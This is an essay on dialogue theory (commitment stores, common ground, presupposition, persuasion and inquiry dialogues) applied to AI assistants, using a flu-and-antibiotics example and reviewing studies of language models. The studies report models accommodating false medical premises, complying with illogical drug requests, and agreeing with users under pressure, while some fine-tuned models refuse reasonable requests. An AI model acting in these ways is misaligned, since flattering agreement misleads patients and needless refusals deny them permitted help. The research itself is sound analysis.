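It is safer to store inferences about the user apart from what the user has said, and to ask before relying on them, as Walton suggests. For example, the model might ask, "Were you hoping for an antibiotic?" If the user says no, the model should delete the inference without requiring an explanation. Some inferences are much better supported than others. "Which antibiotic should I ask for?" is good evidence that the user thinks an antibiotic would help, but poor evidence that the user wants reassurance.

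### Working from a premise without vouching for it

An assistant can concede a claim without asserting it, so it can help a user without agreeing with them. Suppose a user with flu writes, "My doctor has already prescribed amoxicillin. Can I take it with paracetamol?" The answer doesn't depend on whether the prescription was a good idea, so the assistant can accept the prescription as a fact about the user's situation and say separately that antibiotics do not treat flu.

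Another of Krabbe's dialogues shows where this fails. Wilma says that the skating weather will hold, and Bruce predicts a storm. Wilma points out that the almanac predicts a good skating season. Bruce says that it also predicts a storm, and Wilma asks why the almanac would be reliable. But her own argument relied on the almanac, so she has already asserted that it is right. If she now rejects it, she loses that argument and has to fall back on weather reports.

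An assistant that answers a question about the flu with "ask for amoxicillin" is in Wilma's position. Its advice depends on the claim that antibiotics help, so that claim is now one of the assistant's own reasons, and the assistant must defend it. It can avoid this with a conditional answer, such as "If your doctor thinks you have a bacterial infection, the choice of antibiotic depends on which one."

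The assistant also takes on a burden of proof when it uses the fever as a reason, for example by saying that antivirals will help less by now. If the user asks how it knows about the fever, "You told me" is a good answer, but it would be a poor defence of the claim that antibiotics shorten the flu. The burden of proof therefore distinguishes two inputs that the default rules for silence treated alike.

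Presumptions also help with the opposite failure, in which an assistant questions a premise for too long. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, the commentator Larson complains that models keep asking whether something is true after the conversation has moved on to what follows from it. In Larson's example, a physician reports that a biopsy has confirmed a skin cancer. People would turn to treatment and prognosis, but a model tends to ask whether there really was a diagnosis. Larson gives impressions of how models behave but no measurements.

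If the diagnosis is a presumption, the assistant needs a reason to reopen it, such as a new test result that conflicts with the biopsy. Being unable to verify the diagnosis is not enough, because that was just as true when the assistant accepted it.

To work from a premise in this way, a model must register what a user believes without immediately judging it. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, asked nine models to confirm that users held beliefs they had stated. When the belief was false, the models were right only 51% of the time, and they often erred by checking the fact instead of answering the question. Instructing them not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false beliefs to 88%.

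A later version, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), found that accuracy depended heavily on the user's choice of verb. After "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 points higher for true information than for false, while after "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower. The models evidently have the ability, but a medical assistant still needs to check facts, so a developer could ask the model to record the user's claim first and assess it in a separate step.

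### Whether users hear the difference

The approach might fail because users do not notice that the assistant has only conceded something. Someone who reads "OK, your doctor recommended antibiotics. Make sure you finish the course" will probably conclude that the assistant approves of the recommendation. Recording the concession would make no difference, because the user never sees the record.

*The Effect of Hearsay on Speaker Commitment* (Yates, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that saying "I heard that" reduces a speaker's commitment to a claim without removing it. Dutch speakers read short exchanges while sensors recorded activity in the muscle that people use to frown. In some exchanges a speaker said, "Jack is a bachelor. But he is married." In others the speaker began "I heard that Jack is a bachelor" and continued in the same way. Readers frowned less at the second kind, but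 the contradiction still bothered them. Moving "I heard" to the end of the sentence made no detectable difference.

*The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021) found a similar pattern by asking people directly. When a speaker said "Somebody told me that...", participants believed the statement less and held the speaker less responsible if it proved false. When a statement about a specific event had no source given, they commonly took it to be first-hand. This is a reason for assistants to attribute a user's claim to the user when repeating it.

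Both experiments studied people talking to people. Users may be quicker to think an AI endorses a premise it doesn't correct, because they expect information from it and so have more reason to assume it has checked the premise. Cheng and colleagues showed participants messages that implicitly sought validation and asked what kind of support the sender would expect. They chose comfort or reassurance 94% of the time when the message was to a person and 58% when it was to an AI.

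*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) provides the best evidence that warnings from an AI can work. Hedges placed on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong reduced people's acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34% and hardly changed their acceptance of correct turns. Only 69% of the AI's own hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct turns it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the errors it didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%. The differences with the AI's own hedges were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a disclaimer on every premise would teach users to distrust good information, and that disclaimers on only some premises may make the others look approved.

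The assistant should therefore use disclaimers only for doubtful premises, and when it attributes such a premise to the user, it should also give its own view. "You mentioned that your doctor recommended antibiotics" is better than repeating the recommendation as a bare fact, but it may still sound like agreement. "Antibiotics don't work on flu, so your doctor may have had something else in mind. Do you know what they were for?" is much harder to misread. If the assistant has no view, it can say so: "I can't tell whether that diagnosis is right, but if it is, these are the usual treatments." Careful wording doesn't make a reply safe if the reply also gives the user something harmful to act on, as the *MedRedFlag* cases showed.

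None of these experiments tested an assistant that works from a user's premise, but Yates and colleagues' design would suit such a test. An assistant would answer a question that contains a false premise, introducing the premise with "you mentioned" or "if", or not commenting on it, and then deny the premise in its next turn. If readers see less of a contradiction after the first two wordings than after the third, they can distinguish conceding a premise from endorsing it. Researchers should also ask what the readers now believe about antibiotics and what they would do next, because a reader may understand that the assistant never agreed and still ask for amoxicillin.

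## Common ground, presupposition and silent agreement

Argumentation theorists give each party its own store of commitments, while philosophers of language more often describe a conversation with one shared record, the common ground, which holds what the parties mutually take as accepted for the purposes of the conversation. If one record were enough, a developer would not need to keep two. Common ground theory also explains how a claim can become shared without anyone proposing it. For example, a user who asks which antibiotic will shorten the flu presupposes that some antibiotic will.

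### Accepting, believing and taking for granted

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker set out the theory of common ground in "Assertion" (1978) and refined it in "Common Ground" (2002). *Pragmatic Accommodation* (Kissine and Pantazi, 2021) summarises the basic picture. At any moment the parties to a conversation accept certain propositions, which leave some possibilities open. An assertion is an attempt to add a proposition and so rule out some of those possibilities. Suppose it is unsettled whether the user has the flu and whether antibiotics shorten it, which leaves four possibilities. If the user says "I have the flu" and the assistant goes along with it, two remain.

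In the 2002 version, a proposition is common ground if everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, which people can do by believing it, supposing it or pretending. Deigan (2022), in *Stupefying*, asks why it should then matter what gets into the common ground, since a person can accept something during a conversation and leave it believing the opposite. It matters because conversations differ in what people expect to take away from them. Nobody expects the audience of a story to believe it afterwards, but in many other conversations everyone expects the parties to come away believing what they have established, unless new evidence turns up. A conversation about what to take for the flu is of this second kind, so an assistant that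 accepts the claim about antibiotics only to keep the conversation going may well leave the user believing it.

Claims can also enter the common ground without anyone asserting them. Kissine and Pantazi imagine a colleague who arrives late and says that her car wouldn't start. "My car" presupposes that she has one. Strictly speaking, the sentence is appropriate only if her listeners already accept this, but in practice they add it to the common ground. The philosopher David Lewis called this "accommodation" in 1979. The listeners may doubt her excuse but probably won't question whether she has a car, though they probably would object if she said that her camel wouldn't wake up.

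Without accommodation, conversation would be tedious, because a user would have to establish that they own an inhaler before writing "my inhaler isn't helping". But debatable claims can enter a conversation in the same way. In another of Kissine and Pantazi's examples, a daughter tells her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle, and he has never heard of a fiancé. He can protest, "Hey! Wait a minute. I didn't know that you had a fiancé." The same protest about Seattle would be odd, because she has just told him about the move. The linguist Kai von Fintel uses this protest as a test for presuppositions, and an evaluator can apply it to prompts. The question "Which antibiotic will shorten my flu?" presupposes that antibiotics shorten the flu, since "Wait a minute, I didn't know that antibiotics shortened the flu" is a natural reply.

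Accommodation may also change what people believe in the long term, whereas Stalnaker's theory requires only that they accept the presupposition for the moment. As evidence, Kissine and Pantazi point to experiments in a tradition that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began, in which people tacitly took on false presuppositions.

Some presuppositions are about the conversation itself. A user who writes "As you said earlier, antibiotics shorten the flu" presupposes that the assistant said so. Von Fintel argues that people cannot accommodate presuppositions of this type, because no mental adjustment can change what somebody has already said. Kissine and Pantazi doubt that this explains the linguistic data, but an assistant should still check the transcript for the earlier statement before going along with the user's claim.

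### Understanding a claim and accepting it

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied a different process, grounding, in which the parties establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Schaefer's "Contributing to Discourse" (1989) divides each contribution into two phases. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, perhaps by nodding, repeating it or saying something relevant next. Clark and Schaefer call the second phase "acceptance", which is easy to confuse with Stalnaker's term. In their sense, a hearer can accept a contribution and still think it is false.

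An assistant can show that it understands a claim while rejecting it, as in "You're hoping an antibiotic will get you better sooner, but it won't work on flu." The first half shows understanding, and the second half rejects the claim. A reply of "OK" is ambiguous because it could mean "I follow" or "I agree". A record of the conversation therefore needs two entries for each claim the user makes, one for whether the assistant has shown that it understood the claim and one for whether it has accepted it.

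AI researchers sometimes use "grounding" for both. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) counts correcting a user's false belief as an act of grounding. It also cites Shaikh and others, who found that dialogue written by language models was 77.5% less likely than human conversation to include grounding acts, and often presumed common ground instead.

### Separate records and a table of open proposals

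Some linguists track each speaker's commitments as well as the common ground. Christine Gunlogson's dissertation *True to Form* (2001) gives each speaker a commitment set and uses the two sets to explain intonation. A falling "It's raining" commits the speaker. A rising "It's raining?" attributes the commitment to the hearer, so it sounds natural when the hearer has just walked in with a wet raincoat and strange when the hearer shows no sign of knowing about the weather. A single shared record could not represent this difference, because in neither case have both people accepted that it is raining.

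Farkas and Bruce (2010), in "On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions", add the Table, which holds assertions and questions the parties have not yet resolved. A speaker who asserts something becomes committed to it and puts it on the Table as a proposal. If the hearer agrees, both are committed, so the claim moves from the Table into the common ground. If the hearer disagrees, the conversation is in a "crisis" until one of them backs down or they agree to disagree. A yes-or-no question puts both answers on the Table without committing anyone to either.

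Their paper deals with assertions and yes-or-no questions, but Lewis's accommodation is easy to add to its model. In the table below, p is the claim that antibiotics shorten the flu, and each row after the second is an alternative to what comes above it.

| Move | User's commitments | Assistant's commitments | On the Table | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: "Antibiotics shorten the flu." | p | | p | |
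| The assistant agrees | | | | p |
| The assistant disagrees | p | not p | p, not p | |
| User: "Do antibiotics shorten the flu?" | | | p or not p? | |
| User: "Which antibiotic will shorten my flu?" | | | which one? | p, unless the assistant objects |

In the last row, p never reaches the Table. The open question is which antibiotic to take, and anyone who answers it has passed the point where p could be discussed.

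Putting an assertion on the Table doesn't guarantee it much scrutiny either. Farkas and Bruce treat agreement as the default response to an assertion, so a hearer who carries on has accepted it, much as in Hamblin's system. They also remove a claim from the individual lists once it is common ground, since both parties now share it. An assistant's developer should keep the entry, because the assistant may later need to know whether it accepted the claim from the user or introduced it.

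Deigan goes further and argues that people can accept even the main point of an assertion without examining it. Some philosophers had suggested that manipulative speech works mainly through background content such as presuppositions, because listeners pay attention to what a speaker openly asserts. Deigan's counterexample is Eben Byers, who took a tonic of radium dissolved in water on a physician's recommendation in the late 1920s. He took some 1,400 bottles in two years, and a newspaper headline later reported that his jaw had come off. The tonic's promoters had openly claimed that its alpha rays set up "revitalizing forces" in the glands. Someone with only a vague idea of alpha rays cannot tell what would count for or against this claim, and may just go along with it.

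Deigan calls this stupefying, but doesn't recommend avoiding it altogether, because students often have to accept a claim before they can understand it. For an assistant, the argument means that a filter for presuppositions would be incomplete, because a user may state a false claim outright, in technical language, and the assistant may still build on it. The assistant's own technical explanations can have the same effect on users.

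### Replying to a loaded question

Walton's account of the fallacy of many questions, for instance in *The Fallacy of Many Questions* (1999), explains how to handle the last row of the table. On this account, a question presupposes whatever the respondent becomes committed to by giving any direct answer. The question about cheating on tax returns, for example, has two direct answers, and both concede the cheating. The questioner is at fault for pressing for one of them when the respondent has not accepted the presupposition. The respondent should object to the question, and the questioner should split it up, asking first whether the respondent ever cheated and then, if so, whether the cheating has stopped.

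A plain "no" is therefore a poor way to reject a question's false presupposition. If a user asks, "Will amoxicillin shorten my flu more than azithromycin will?", "no" is true, but it leaves the user thinking that azithromycin may be just as good. The assistant has to say that neither drug will shorten the flu, and it can then mention antivirals, which do.

After the test shows bacterial pneumonia, "Which antibiotic should I ask for?" no longer rests on an unsupported assumption, and an assistant that objected would be disputing a settled point.

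### Experiments on false presuppositions

*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in German. The researchers wrote 1,104 questions that falsely took for granted that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had applauded after a centre-left leader's speech at the centre-right party's conference. The researchers put each question to each model three times and classified the answers by hand. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its answers, Llama in 16% and Mistral in 2%.

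GPT-4o was better at rejecting presuppositions about unlikely activities, such as karaoke (94% rejected), than those about ordinary ones, such as giving a speech (74%). The claim about antibiotics resembles the presuppositions about ordinary activities, since many people find it plausible.

In the second experiment, Lachenmaier and colleagues used 38 policy statements from an official voting advice tool. They asked directly whether a party held a position, and also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had found out that the party held a position when it actually held the opposite one. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38% of its answers, accepted it in 41% and was imprecise in the rest. Llama rejected it in 21% of answers and Mistral in 10%.

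The direct questions showed how much of this was due to ignorance. When GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false presupposition on all three attempts in only 53% of cases. When it had answered at most one correctly, it accommodated the presupposition on all three attempts in 85% of cases. Knowing the facts helped, but GPT-4o still did not reject false presuppositions reliably. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate the human habit of avoiding contradiction to save face. GPT-4o correctly answered 90% of the direct questions that called for a yes and 64% of those that called for a no. This gap fits their suggestion, but also a simpler habit of saying yes.

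In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, tested models with medical requests instead of questions. They chose 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The five models they tested could match the two names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked for text that made sense only if the names belonged to different drugs. In an example from Mass General Brigham's press release, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, the model is told that Tylenol has new side effects and asked to write a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug.

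Three GPT models complied with all 50 requests. The most resistant model, Llama 3 70B, rejected 21. Telling GPT-4o that it was allowed to refuse raised its rejections from none to 31. When the prompt also told it to recall the facts about the drugs first, it rejected 47 and gave the right reason. So the models had the information they needed to object, but they helped with the task by default.

Chen and colleagues also trained two of the models on 300 examples of rejecting illogical requests. GPT-4o mini then rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that it had not seen in training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the other model, Llama 3 8B, complied with only 12. The researchers consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but if the true rates are close to these, the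 models would refuse many patients' reasonable questions.

### Newer models and premises inside tasks

Models that reason at length before answering are somewhat better at challenging false presuppositions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Averaged over the five levels, models with reasoning switched on left 26 to 42% of the false claims unchallenged. At the strongest level, they left 37 to 70% unchallenged. The models were from 2025 and included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

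Reasoning did not always improve accuracy on true claims. In one small model, Qwen 3 8B, it raised accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% but lowered accuracy on true ones from 77% to 70%. Its gain on false claims may come partly from a greater tendency to disagree.

The drug requests suggested that a task can keep a model from correcting a false premise. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by presenting 300 false premises to eight models, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the premises when they appeared alone and 10% when they appeared inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which did best inside a task, corrected 80% there.

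These numbers probably overstate the problem. The task prompts discouraged unsolicited commentary, so a model that kept quiet was partly following instructions. The researchers also tried up to ten task wordings per premise, and the median number needed to produce a failure ranged from one to four across the models. Still, real users do ask for "just the email, no comments", and a test that presents false claims only on their own would miss how models handle them in such requests.

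Whether a model corrects a user's false assumption may also depend on what the assumption is about. *FPCO-Dialog*, a 2026 benchmark of conversations about images, includes questions that misdescribe what a picture shows. The models corrected mistakes about what something was more often than mistakes about where it was. When the mistake was about location, they often answered the main question without correcting it. *FPCO-Dialog* cautions that this difference may depend on the particular words swapped in to create the mistakes.

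### Why not check every presupposition?

Having a model list and check every presupposition of a question can catch false ones, but it can also lead the model to reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods of this type in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, using questions with true presuppositions as well as false ones. The methods that caught the most false presuppositions also tended to reject the most true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly judged 96% of the false presuppositions but only 31% of the true ones. The main fault was that the checking step often rejected whatever it could not confirm, which for an assistant would include the user's report of three days of fever.

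Because most questions are sound, a model that wrongly rejects even a minority of true presuppositions can be mistaken in most of its objections. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real chats and judged that about 13 contained a false presupposition. On an easier set of general-knowledge questions, Gemini with web search correctly judged 94% of the false presuppositions and 76% of the true ones. At those rates, if each of the 100 chat questions had exactly one presupposition, the model would object to about 12 of the 13 false ones and 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

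When the researchers weighted their scores by the 13% figure, simply answering the question did best overall. This may not hold in medicine, because their scoring treats a needless correction and a missed one as equally bad, whereas a missed one can harm a patient much more. They also note that false presuppositions may be more common in lay people's medical questions than in ordinary chats.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of them with false presuppositions. Measures of a model's confidence in its answer barely distinguished the two halves, scoring 0.50 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that an assistant can't rely on low confidence to decide which questions to check for false presuppositions.

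### "Right?" and "maybe?"

A user can also press for agreement openly. "Luna is the better choice, right?" puts the claim on the Table, commits the user to it and asks the assistant to commit to it too. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put questions like this to 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. On average, the models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. The rate fell to 41% when the user ended with "right?" and rose to 68% with "maybe?". Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?".

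Adding "right?" to a question makes newer models less likely to agree than older ones. Compared with the neutral question, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. In Claude models, the effect went from plus 7 in Claude 3 Haiku to minus 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 models, including those in which "right?" had lowered it most. Both wordings reveal the same preference, so the drop with "right?" doesn't show that newer models recognize when a user wants agreement. Parikh concludes that the models respond to the form of the request.

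None of these decisions has a correct answer, so the study measures agreement rather than error, and a "no" may be a refusal to choose. The trend across generations also depends on which neutral question is the baseline. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?", both old and new models agreed less often with "right?". The gap between "maybe?" and "right?" is more robust. Some of it may arise because the "maybe?" version can be read as asking whether Luna *might* be better, and a model can answer yes to that for either name. With wording designed to limit that reading, the gap was still about 21 points, though most of it came from "right?" lowering agreement rather than "maybe?" raising it.

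Commitment stores suggest a way to test for this. An evaluator can write several messages that express the same user commitments and contain the same evidence, then check whether the assistant's answer stays the same. "I've settled on Luna" and "Luna is the better choice, right?" would make a reasonable pair. "Maybe?" would not belong with them, because it expresses a weaker commitment.

### What the parties could share and what they do share

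The experiments so far tested whether a model corrects a claim. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tested whether models can identify the common ground between two other people. It used recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route and their maps differ slightly. If the guide's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows one, both can talk about "the parked van" and mean different vans. For 13,077 such expressions, the models had to say whether the two people meant the same thing. The two people did mean the same thing in 72% of cases.

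Given only the dialogue, the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered yes 52% of the time. Adding both maps raised this to 73%, close to the true rate, and improved overall accuracy. Accuracy rose from 59% to 82% where the two people shared an interpretation, but fell from 69% to 52% where the listener had not yet settled on one. A written description of the maps had nearly the same effect as the images. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated what the two people could share as something they had already established.

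The evidence is limited to small open models, whose results differed. Maps made the 4B version of the same model answer yes less often. The models were also judging other people's conversations and could not ask questions. In a chat, a model would make the corresponding mistake if it assumed that a user accepts everything in a leaflet because the text is in its input, or that the user now agrees about viruses because the assistant explained them two turns ago.

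### Computing the common ground

Li and colleagues determined the right answers by comparing the two people's interpretations, which annotators had recorded separately. Gunlogson and Farkas and Bruce treat commitments similarly, since a claim becomes common ground once both speakers hold it. A program can therefore keep a separate store for each speaker and still compute common ground, to a first approximation, by taking the claims that are in both.

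A program cannot recover the separate stores from the common ground. A claim p may be missing from the common ground because nobody has mentioned it, or because the user has asserted it and the assistant has denied it. In the first case the assistant has nothing to do, but in the second it should not give advice that depends on p. Separate stores therefore hold more information about disputed claims, which are the ones that matter here.

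The overlap between the commitment stores leaves out some of what Stalnaker meant by common ground. People share many beliefs that neither has stated, such as that a fever is unpleasant, so a list of conversational moves won't include them. The overlap can also include too much, because two people may be committed to the same sentence but understand it differently, as in the van example. Clark's grounding is the process by which they check for such differences.

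The assistant's log can also differ from the user's impression of what has been agreed. Suppose only explicit concessions count, and the assistant answers the question about antibiotics with "Rest, and drink plenty of water." The log then records p only in the user's store, but by ordinary conversational conventions the user may reasonably think that the assistant has let p stand. The software could keep a record of both the assistant's actual commitments and what an ordinary listener would now take as agreed, and compare them before sending a reply. If the listener would take as agreed a claim that the assistant has reason to reject, the reply needs another sentence, such as "Antibiotics won't help with flu, though." If the only difference is the three days of fever, the assistant can add the fever to its own store without mentioning it.

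## Persuasion dialogue and inquiry dialogue

Whether an assistant may let a claim pass without comment depends partly on the conversation's purpose. A lawyer who ignores a damaging remark in court may lose the case, while someone who ignores a doubtful remark at a picnic is probably being polite. In *Commitment in Dialogue*, Walton and Krabbe sorted dialogues into types by their starting situation, the participants' shared goal and what each participant wants. The table gives their six main types, with examples added.

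| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinion | Resolve it by argument | A patient insists that antibiotics shorten the flu, and a nurse disagrees |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find out whether something is true | Two doctors try to work out why a fever has returned |
| Information seeking | One party knows something the other does not | Pass the information on | A patient asks how long the flu lasts |
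| Deliberation | A need to act | Decide what to do | A couple decide whether to call a doctor tonight |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interest | Reach a deal | A nurse with the flu asks a colleague to swap shifts |
| Quarrel | Antagonism | Vent feelings | A couple argue about who brought the flu home |

The same move can mean different things in different types of dialogue. Walton notes that people in a negotiation concede things to get something in return, and that these concessions have nothing to do with what is true. Suppose a user keeps insisting that antibiotics shorten the flu, and the assistant finally grants that they may help a little. The assistant has compromised as if it were negotiating, but the claim it granted is still false.

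### The rules of persuasion

Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, compared the main rule systems for persuasion and set out what they have in common. In his running example, Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but says the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul grants that the newspapers said so but thinks they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then points to the car's high top speed, and Paul gives up his claim.

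Most of the systems use some version of six moves. In the table, S stands for one or more reasons.

| Move | Replies it allows | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Why p? Claim not p. Concede p. | Gains p |
| Why p? | p since S. Retract p. | No change |
| p since S | For any reason in S, ask why or concede it | Gains the reasons in S, and in some systems also p or "if S, then p" |
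| Concede p | None | Gains p |
| Retract p | None | Loses p |
| Question p | Claim p. Claim not p. Retract p. | None listed |

Some systems also let a party answer an argument with a counterargument, as Olga does. In all but a few systems, a claim commits only the person who makes it. Prakken calls Mackenzie's rule, which also adds the claim to the hearer's store, "quite nonstandard".

In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the outcome depends only on the participants' commitment stores. The person defending the main claim wins as soon as the other side concedes it, and loses by retracting it. Either side can concede a smaller point without losing. Olga concedes the point about the airbag and still wins, and an assistant can likewise concede that the user's doctor recommended antibiotics.

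Paul loses by retracting, but he never concedes that his car is unsafe, so at the end only Olga's commitment store contains that claim. An assistant that cannot answer an objection can likewise retract its own claim and say that it is no longer sure, without accepting the user's claim. An assistant that apologises and agrees both retracts and concedes, and a good objection often justifies only the retraction. "My doctor said the same" justifies neither, because the assistant can answer it.

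In other systems, something besides the commitment stores can decide the outcome. A court, for example, can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence throughout. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that antibiotics don't work on viruses can mark an assistant wrong even if the user and the assistant fully agree.

### Keeping track of unanswered claims

Prakken's own system also tracks who is ahead at each point in the dialogue. Every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. A move is "in" if someone has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out", so a move that nobody has answered is in. A move is out if at least one attack on it is in. Whoever made the opening claim is ahead as long as that claim is in. PERSUASIO, which a later section describes, implements Prakken's approach with language models.

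Let p again be the claim that antibiotics shorten the flu.

| Move | Status of p | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The user claims p | In | The user |
| The assistant asks why | Out | The assistant |
| The user cites the doctor's remark as a reason | In | The user |
| The assistant accepts that the doctor said so, but argues that antibiotics do nothing to viruses | Out | The assistant |

The last row assumes that the assistant's argument is stronger, which the underlying logic has to determine. Suppose the user now writes, "I know what my doctor told me." This adds no new reason, so p stays out. If the assistant concedes p anyway, the concession brings p back in and the user wins, even though nobody has answered the argument about viruses. The rules allow this and determine only who wins, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the assistant had a good reason to concede has to check which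 arguments were undefeated at that point.

The score also helps with silence, which the earlier rules handled badly. If the assistant answers the user's first claim with "Rest, and drink plenty of water," its store doesn't gain p, because it has conceded nothing. But p is in, because nobody has attacked it. A developer who kept both records could see that the assistant has neither accepted nor addressed the claim. The claim about three days of fever would have the same status, so someone still has to decide which unanswered claims need an answer.

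A party can avoid losing by endlessly challenging every premise and every reason given for it. Prakken calls this filibustering and mentions two remedies. The parties can start with a body of knowledge that neither may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the premise. After such a reversal, an assistant that kept asking how the user knew about the fever would have to give a reason to doubt that there was one, much as with Krabbe's presumptions.

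Some useful questions fit the system poorly because they are neither attacks nor surrenders. In Prakken's example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether it was the summer holiday, before suggesting that students are all away in summer. An assistant that asks, "What did your doctor prescribe, and for which illness?" may also be working towards an objection, or may just need the information.

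Prakken suggests that persuasion differs from inquiry, deliberation and information seeking mainly because one side's win is the other's loss. This makes persuasion a risky model for a whole conversation with an assistant. A developer who rewarded an assistant for winning would teach it to resist good evidence, such as a test that shows pneumonia, as well as bad evidence.

A hearer can also be too easy to persuade. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, study a simple dialogue in which the responder adds everything the persuader asserts to its own beliefs and ends the dialogue as soon as it finds the topic acceptable. In their example, the responder starts with belief b and will accept the topic only if its beliefs are exactly a, b and c, or exactly b, c and d. A persuader who asserts b, then c, then a succeeds. If the same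 persuader, with the same beliefs, asserts a, d, c, e and then b, the responder's beliefs never match either combination, so it is never convinced. The conclusion reached by someone who accepts every statement and stops listening once convinced can therefore depend on the order in which the statements arrive.

### Two accounts of inquiry

In Walton's account of inquiry, the participants try to prove a disputed claim from premises they have established as known to be true. If they can't, they try to show that the existing evidence is insufficient. They check premises before using them so that they have little or nothing to take back later. Walton calls this kind of dialogue cumulative and compares it to Aristotle's demonstration, in which the premises must be better known than the conclusion.

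These standards would keep the claim about antibiotics out of the assistant's advice, since nobody could establish it. They would also keep out the fever, because the assistant cannot check it, even though the user needs advice about it today. Illness is a poor fit for a dialogue without retractions because patients' conditions change, as this user's does with the pneumonia. The assistant could have avoided retracting its advice by saying at the start, "Antibiotics won't help unless you also develop a bacterial infection," which would have been better advice anyway.

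Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, take nearly the opposite approach to premises. They designed their system with medicine in mind, where knowledge is often incomplete and inconsistent, so every belief in the system is open to defeat. Two agents each start with private beliefs, which can be facts or if-then rules. An agent can open a dialogue on a topic, assert an argument, or propose to close the dialogue. When an agent asserts an argument, the premises go into that agent's commitment store and stay there, because the system has no move for retracting them.

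Each agent may build arguments from its own beliefs and anything in the other's commitment store. In one example, agent 2 believes b, and agent 1 believes the rule "if b, then c". Agent 2 asserts b, and agent 1 uses it to argue for c. This adds b to agent 1's store, so agent 1 is committed to b without having explicitly conceded it. In the same way, the assistant that names two antibiotics for the flu would be committed to the premise behind its recommendation, provided someone first writes out that premise.

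Black and Hunter define two forms of inquiry. In an argument inquiry, the agents look for arguments for a claim that neither could construct alone, without checking whether those arguments survive objections. In a warrant inquiry, they also collect the counterarguments, the counterarguments to those, and so on, and work out whether the original argument survives.

Black and Hunter's main result is that both forms are sound and complete. *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* (2015), which is about a different system, explains these terms by comparison with a single reasoner who has all the parties' beliefs. An inquiry is sound if this reasoner would reach every conclusion the parties reach, and complete if the parties reach every conclusion the reasoner could. Black and Hunter's result depends on both agents following an "exhaustive" strategy, asserting every argument that could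 affect the outcome. The agents could instead merge their beliefs at the start, but in medicine that may violate privacy, and there may be too many beliefs to share.

### What soundness means when a belief is false

Soundness in this sense means faithfulness to the parties' beliefs, which may be false. Each belief in the system has a preference level, with 1 the most preferred, and an argument is only as strong as its least preferred premise. Suppose the user argues, "I have the flu, and if someone has the flu, antibiotics help." The assistant can take "you have the flu" from the user's store and add its own rule, "if someone has the flu, antibiotics do not help." The belief that the user has the flu is at level 1.

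| Level of the user's rule | Level of the assistant's rule | Result of a warrant inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | The user's argument fails |
| 1 | 1 | The user's argument fails, because a tie is enough to defeat it |
| 1 | 2 | The user's argument stands |

In the last row, the inquiry concludes that antibiotics will help. This conclusion is sound in Black and Hunter's sense, because a single reasoner with the same beliefs and levels would reach it too. An argument inquiry would return the user's argument in all three cases, since it doesn't weigh objections. If the user actually has a cold, the assistant may have no grounds for an objection, and the conclusion will rest on the user's mistake.

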